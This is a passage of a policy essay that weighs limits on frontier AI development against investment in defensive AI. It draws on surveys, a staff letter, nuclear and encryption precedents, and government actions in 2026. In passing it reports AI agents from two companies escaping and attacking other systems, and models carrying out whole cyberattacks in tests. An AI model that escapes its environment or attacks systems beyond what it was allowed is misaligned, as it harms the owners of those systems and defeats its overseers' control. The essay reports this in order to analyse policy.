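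Small differences in wording can change what such forecasts mean. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, because it had treated answers to one question as direct forecasts when the question had asked people to predict a collective judgment. The 2026 survey also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median answer gave a 50 per cent chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, but this didn't count as restricting a first release because both models were already public.

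### What specialists say about policy

Most surveys of specialists ask people to rate policies one at a time, which makes it hard to compare limits with defence. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on how effective they thought 27 measures would be, including outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Three of its authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

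Experts disagree more about compute limits than about the general idea of a threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports how far 166 experts agreed with 98 statements in the second half of 2024. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different thresholds should trigger different responses, such as closer scrutiny, extra safeguards or a pause in development. They disagreed about what role training compute should play. The survey predates most of the evidence on run-time compute and small models described earlier, which would probably have given sceptics of compute thresholds more arguments.

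The most relevant survey for defensive AI is by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in the project. Forty-two experts answered the questions on cybersecurity. The think tank's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 88 per cent expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains to cyber defence, but 57 per cent expected the balance to shift towards attackers in the near term. These views are compatible because defenders can improve a great deal while attackers improve more, as in the early stages of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

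The 57 per cent figure represents 24 of 42 cyber experts. Even if the institute had chosen them at random, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way, so there may be no majority among cyber experts in general. The 93 per cent who wanted mandatory rules on AI's cyber risks are a much clearer majority, but these rules could mean a compute cap, a duty to report incidents or a deadline for installing fixes.

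People can approve of audits, thresholds and better defences without having to choose between them. It would be more informative to ask specialists to divide an imaginary $100 million and a year of a legislature's attention between limits and defence for each kind of danger.

### The letter from AI company staff

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

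The letter asks for what Carlsmith calls building the brakes, not for a pause or slowdown now, so people who disagree about when to use the brakes could all sign it. Some signatories had seen unreleased models and internal test results, so their concern is some evidence of the danger. They also had money and careers at stake in the companies, which could lead them to play down the danger or favour rules that protect whichever company is ahead.

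The signatories chose to sign, so we can't tell from their number what share of AI staff agrees with them. An employee who didn't sign may have opposed the letter or just been away. Signing was also fairly safe for staff at Anthropic and OpenAI once those companies had endorsed the letter. A secret ballot of all staff would be far better evidence of opinion inside the companies.

### What the public wants

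In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Around eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of the government protecting workers.

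A majority already wanted to slow AI down in 2023. In a poll that year for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI safety, 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow it down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The questions differ, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't mean that concern has fallen. But after three years of such majorities, there is still no federal law that slows AI development, which suggests that few voters had made such a law a condition of their support.

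Larger majorities also choose the cautious answer in polls when it sounds harmless. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters chose a careful approach that manages risks over rapid advancement that keeps the United States ahead of countries like China. A company could be careful in this sense by testing its models thoroughly, without slowing down.

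CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most people wanted AI slowed down but very few wanted it stopped completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both wishes would be hard to satisfy without an agreement that also slowed China. The survey doesn't settle whether people would support a temporary pause, which falls somewhere between slowing and stopping.

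Fear of catastrophe may not be the main reason people want AI slowed, since the public thinks a disaster is less likely than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Experts gave 62 per cent and superforecasters 70 per cent. If many people mainly want to protect jobs, they might welcome a compute cap for reasons unrelated to safety, and better cyber defences would do little to change their minds.

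There is less polling on defensive AI. The closest is a 2025 Gallup poll, reported in Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). Only 37 per cent of Americans thought AI would help national security, while nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Neither figure measures support for defensive AI, because people who expect such attacks might want more spending on AI defence precisely because they think AI makes the country less safe.

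### Did the midterms show support for a pause?

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, points out in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 went against the industry. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on building data centres. New Hampshire's governor, Kelly Ayotte, took up a similar call and won re-election. Krueger founded Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about AI, and is a co-author of the hardwired pause.

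These results are good evidence that many voters oppose new data centres, but weak evidence of why. A vote to block one counts the same whether the voter is worried about electricity bills or dangerous AI. Ballot measures on data centres are also probably held mostly in places where opposition is already strong. Two governors' races, each fought over many issues, can't show how candidates who backed a moratorium did across the country.

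Krueger's better evidence comes from polls. He cites surveys in which Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause, and says that most, including 70 per cent of Democrats, would even support American companies pausing alone until Congress acts. These polls measure support for a pause more directly than a vote about a building does, though people may answer differently after hearing how a pause would affect their pensions or competition with China.

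A ban on data centres is also a poor substitute for a pause. Companies can build elsewhere, and a data centre that never opens can't run defensive AI either. Krueger agrees that a ban isn't enough, so he wants to control the chips. Still, politicians who watched Hinojosa and Ayotte win may now consider it safer to oppose the industry, whatever the voters' reasons were. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has already called for Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI at the top of their agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Pollsters could test whether voters also want a pause by asking people in places where nobody plans to build a data centre.

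## What each approach costs to govern

If Congress adopted the pause that Ansari wants, some institution would have to define it, check that companies kept to it and punish those that didn't, perhaps for years. Using AI for defence requires less coercion but many more participants, because somebody has to pay for it in every hospital, school and water company. Governments' past attempts to control dangerous technologies give a rough idea of the effort and expense involved, although none of those technologies changed as fast as AI.

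### Inspectors for uranium

Advocates of an international limit on AI often cite the control of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised never to acquire them. In exchange, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accept inspections. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it now.

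Inspection is the cheap part of enforcing limits on AI development. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that its nuclear inspectors made more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 places in 2024. The agency has about 350 inspectors and a budget of €384 million, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. At that rate of about nine checks per inspector a year, checking 20 AI sites every week would take about 120 inspectors.

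Diplomacy and force are far more burdensome. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who oppose treating AI this way, include decades of negotiation and even military confrontation among the burdens. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which examines how governments could use chips to govern AI, notes that the nuclear rules developed over several decades in response to international crises. For example, the IAEA gained wider powers only after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991.

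Using force can also end inspections. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA (2026) said that its inspectors had stopped all field checks in Iran in February 2026 because of the fighting, and had since made only one routine visit to a power station. A state that bombed a rival's data centre to enforce a pause might likewise be unable to find out which chips had survived.

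### Does the comparison fit AI?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares training a model with enriching uranium for a reactor or a bomb. Few countries can do either on a large scale, and inspectors can watch the equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar point in reply to critics who say that nobody can inspect software, noting that although a finished model is software, making one takes expensive machines and a great deal of energy. It also suggests that an AI agency could start small, as the IAEA did when its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

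The case against comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that AI has no equivalent of uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China and that anyone can copy a better method. Even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI gains value gradually as it improves, so a country always benefits from getting a little further ahead. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use. A power station doesn't need bomb-grade uranium, so the United States can supply fuel to countries that agree not to enrich their own. But an AI model that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

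These objections are strongest against attempts to stop existing models from spreading, which Toner also considers hopeless in the long run. They are weaker against a limit on new training runs, which still take huge numbers of chips. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but that nothing comparable exists for AI capabilities. Inspectors would have to count chips instead, as in the hardwired pause.

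Limits on AI development are difficult to enforce because the number of chips needed for a given training run keeps falling. Nuclear inspectors use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. If a state had hidden 10,000 AI chips, its breakout time for a training run like Astra's (100,000 chips for five months) would be 50 months. If training methods improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, the same run on those chips would take less than two and a half months three years later. As Toner's comparison with uranium suggests, an AI agency would have to tighten its rules much more often than the IAEA does.

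Arms control also includes agreements that restrict what states do with a technology without limiting the technology itself. Klyman and Piliero cite a Cold War agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships and to give warning of some of them. A similar agreement could require warning of large training runs or AI accidents. The United States also shared with the Soviet Union a type of lock that kept unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons, because each side was safer if the other had it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that scholars turn to such norms and transparency where formal verification is too hard. These agreements need few inspectors, but they wouldn't stop a company from building a system it can't control.

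### Encryption and the limits of export control

In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption software. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that it also proposed a back door that would let officials read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court decisions and executive action eventually ended the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking.

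The controls made people less secure for years after they ended. To satisfy the rules, American companies sold weaker encryption abroad, some of it with keys only 40 bits long. A computer that tries ten million keys a second can test all 1.1 trillion or so possible 40-bit keys in about 30 hours. Many programs kept the weak "export" modes after the government relaxed the rules around 2000, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and websites into using them.

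People can copy an open-weight file or a new training method across a border as easily as an encryption program short enough to print on a T-shirt. That comparison works poorly for a training run that needs 100,000 chips. The weak export modes in encryption software also show that rules holding back a defensive technology can do damage that outlasts the rules.

### A research moratorium that ended

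In October 2014, after safety lapses in federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which make a virus more infectious or dangerous in order to learn how it might evolve. The pause covered influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and it stopped 21 projects. Scientists objected that they needed some of the work to prepare vaccines and treatments, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of the projects. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of individual projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt while officials wrote stricter rules.

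A government can end a moratorium when it has something to replace it with, which is somewhat reassuring for people who fear that a temporary AI pause would become permanent. But the ten exemptions show how hard it was to write a rule that covered only the dangerous work. Nobody can tell whether the moratorium prevented an accident, because the projects it stopped might not have caused one.

The government could act quickly in 2014 because it funded the research. It had much less power over private laboratories and none over most foreign ones. Companies pay for frontier AI themselves, so a moratorium would need a law or an emergency order. Klyman and Piliero suggest a narrower measure borrowed from virus research, in which companies carry out strict risk assessments in secure facilities before they release advanced systems.

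### Power, surveillance and lost benefits

Kapoor and Narayanan call a government's action "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, puts the burden on people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A compute cap passed by Congress would do the first two, and an emergency order could do all three. They also expect restrictions to extend from chips to open-weight models, and perhaps to AI researchers' travel, as capabilities spread, and they ask supporters to say which restrictions they would rule out. The request is reasonable, and even the hardwired pause meets it only in part, because better algorithms could create pressure to extend the controls to ideas and consumer chips.

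How much surveillance a limit requires depends on what it forbids. A register of chips mainly affects the owners of data centres. Scher considers a much more intrusive kind of rule, meant to prevent AI from automating forbidden research. An agreement might cap code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score below some threshold on tests of AI research. Inspectors would have to examine the data. If the data came to 10 trillion tokens, the cap would still allow 500 billion tokens of code, so the test scores would probably matter more. A model kept bad at AI research would probably also be worse at repairing software, since both depend on programming.

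A few governments would control an international limit on AI development. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that countries without nuclear weapons and people who live near nuclear facilities have little say in how nuclear rules are enforced. Most of the world would be in a similar position under an AI agreement between the United States and China.

Large companies could also gain control of the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that an AI regulator might end up serving the companies it is supposed to supervise. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton may allow leading companies to set up their own organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The companies know more about their systems than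 any official does, but they would benefit from standards that smaller competitors could not afford to meet.

Of a limit's drawbacks, the benefits it prevents are the hardest to measure. Gan could calculate what customers would lose only because he specified the value of AI in advance. In 1995, few people could have predicted how much commerce would depend on encryption. The nuclear treaty reduced this loss by sharing peaceful technology with countries that accepted inspections. An AI agreement could similarly offer countries that accept inspections access to the best existing models, though that would spread some of the capabilities that had worried governments.

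### Why defence is underfunded

Organisations spend too little on defence because much of the benefit goes to others. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, take this argument from Bengio and colleagues. Suppose better protection would cost a hospital $100,000 a year, but save it $60,000 in expected losses and save its patients, suppliers and neighbouring hospitals another $90,000. Society would gain $50,000 overall, but the hospital would lose $40,000, so it wouldn't buy the protection. A grant of a little over $40,000 a year would make the protection worth buying for the hospital.

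Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect grants for defence because they require legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to act. The US government isn't good at any of this. But a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order, and voters may be satisfied to see the burden fall on the companies that created the danger. A government can therefore choose limits because they are easier to impose, even where defence would do more good.

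Kapoor and Narayanan believe defence would still be much less burdensome than strict nonproliferation. They may be right, but they don't add up the cost of protecting every school and power company, and the slow repairs to PHP suggest money alone would not be enough.

Defence also raises a question of fairness, because a hospital that buys protection against AI attacks is paying for a danger that somebody else's product increased. Simons and colleagues mention the objection that talk of resilience makes technological change sound inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust to it. They note that technology companies have invoked resilience when arguing against regulation.

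### Who gets the best defences first

The strongest defensive models have gone first to organisations that were already well protected, such as the large companies in Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places that are now badly defended. They want these places to have AI-assisted security testing, and they want outside experts to be rewarded for finding flaws in more than technology companies' products.

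A wait of a few months can cancel the benefit of early access. Suppose Glasswing's partners get a new model immediately, while a school district gets it after three months and needs another two to find and repair the flaws in its systems. If open-weight models catch up after four months, the low end of AISI's range, attackers will have a similar model for a month before the district finishes. Companies have good reason to choose their first users carefully, because each additional user is another chance for the model to leak, but this caution leaves the weakest organisations until last.

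Defenders also come to depend on a few suppliers. The June 2026 access order took Mythos 5 away from its users overnight, and a technical failure or a company's own decision could do the same. Simons and colleagues point out that once a technology is part of critical infrastructure, society becomes more vulnerable to its failure. The US government depends on the same companies for information about how dangerous their models are, according to a report summarised in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*.

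### Defences that can be misused

A monitor that checks requests to an AI system for signs of a planned biological attack could also check for signs of a planned strike or protest. Its operator would only have to change its instructions, because it already has access to the messages. New dangers have expanded government surveillance before. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, terrorists used dynamite widely after its invention, and this contributed to the growth of FBI surveillance. Defensive monitoring could be more intrusive than a limit on training, since it reaches every customer while a limit affects a few hundred data centres.

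Tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, can help attackers too. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that fuzzers, which have been freely available for years, mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Frontier models may not follow this pattern, because in AISI's tests they carried out whole attacks, which a fuzzer can't do.

Rules against attack tools can also hinder defenders. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. Scher considers this the closest precedent for international controls on a type of software. Security researchers complained that the wording covered tools and information they needed to report flaws to colleagues abroad, and in 2017 the group added exemptions for that work.

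### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee it all. The accord has no legal force. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

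In early December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors could therefore start a month before there were agreed standards to check against. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, 120 days after its creation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm adds that since June the government has also had a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release.

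The accord makes defensive monitoring inside companies easier, because the controls are supposed to stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly. It doesn't slow development, though outside auditors would gain experience that could help with a later limit.

Trump has made international limits harder to achieve. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were already using, which makes defensive AI an argument against slowing down. The administration does favour limits on China. On 16 November it tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to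 The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The two countries also agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and creating a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese computers, such a channel could help persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. The dialogue therefore helps most with defence and the danger of war, though shared tests could also be a first step towards verifying a limit on AI development.

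When Trump met Xi Jinping on 19 November, they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it.

China dismissed American AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering" and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. But he was responding to Amodei, who had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger and wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so his answer is weak evidence of how China would react to a pause on equal terms. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according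 to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Euronews contrasted the two leaders' positions in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's position makes joint safety work easier, but it makes any limit that preserves an American lead harder to achieve.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the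 AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It has also set up a whistleblower channel, which may be a cheaper way to learn about hidden projects than inspections.

These powers mostly make it easier to restrict release, but a new case could extend them to work done before release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission is planning formal proceedings against the two companies over the summer's attacks by their agents. The AI Act exempts research, but the Commission might treat the attacks as a failure to assess risks during internal work. Publicly, it says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Any penalty could lead to a dispute with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

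None of these positions includes a cap on training compute. A government that wanted either approach on a larger scale would face these costs:

| Approach | Cost | Who bears it | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Enforcement, possibly by force | Taxpayers, and civilians if it leads to war | Start with a few sites and expand gradually |
| Limits | Concentrated power | Countries and citizens with no say | Require several international bodies to approve; say in advance where controls stop |
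| Limits | Surveillance | Data-centre owners, and researchers if rules cover ideas | Count chips; use AI inspectors that answer only yes or no |
| Limits | Protected incumbents | New companies and customers | Regulate the approved developers |
| Limits | Benefits forgone | Patients, customers and defenders | Share existing technology with countries that accept inspection |
| Defence | Underfunding | Small organisations and their users | Public money; rewards for finding flaws in more kinds of system |
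| Defence | Unequal access | Schools, hospitals and small agencies | AI-assisted testing for badly defended organisations |
| Defence | Dependence on a few companies | Everyone who relies on their models | Outside auditors; testing by governments |
| Defence | Monitoring of citizens | Anyone whose messages the monitor reads | Defences that need no central authority |
| Defence | Tools that help attackers | Owners who are slow to repair | Earlier access for vetted defenders |
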